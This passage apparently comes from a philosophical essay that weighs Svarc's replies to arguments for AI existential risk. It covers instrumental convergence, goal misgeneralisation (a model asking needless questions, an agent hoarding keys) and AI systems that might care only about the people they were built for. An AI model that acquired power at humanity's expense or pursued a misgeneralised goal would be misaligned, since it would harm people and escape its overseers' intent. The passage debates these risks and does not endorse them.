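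The second objection is instrumental convergence. Svarc replies, much as Thorstad does, that an agent can want some power without wanting it at humanity's expense. In terms of the inequality, Cappelen and his co-authors would have to show that C, D and R together usually outweigh W, T and F, and Svarc says they offer no such argument.

They also argue that present alignment methods do not inspire confidence, and cite research on AI systems that learned the wrong goal in training. In one example, a language model asked unnecessary questions before doing a sum. Svarc points out that this is very far from wanting to destroy humanity. But this example, like that of the agent that hoarded keys, is a poor guide to how serious a more powerful system's mistakes would be.

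The last objection is that even if some AI systems are indifferent to humans, companies will be under pressure to design others that aren't. Svarc replies that the same pressure should favour systems that don't want to destroy humanity. Customers would presumably pay more for an AI that cared about them, which makes complete indifference less likely. But an AI built to serve one company or country might care only about the people in it. Everyone else would be safe only if trading with them, or avoiding the damage they could do in a fight, was worth more to the agents than what the agents gave up by sparing them.
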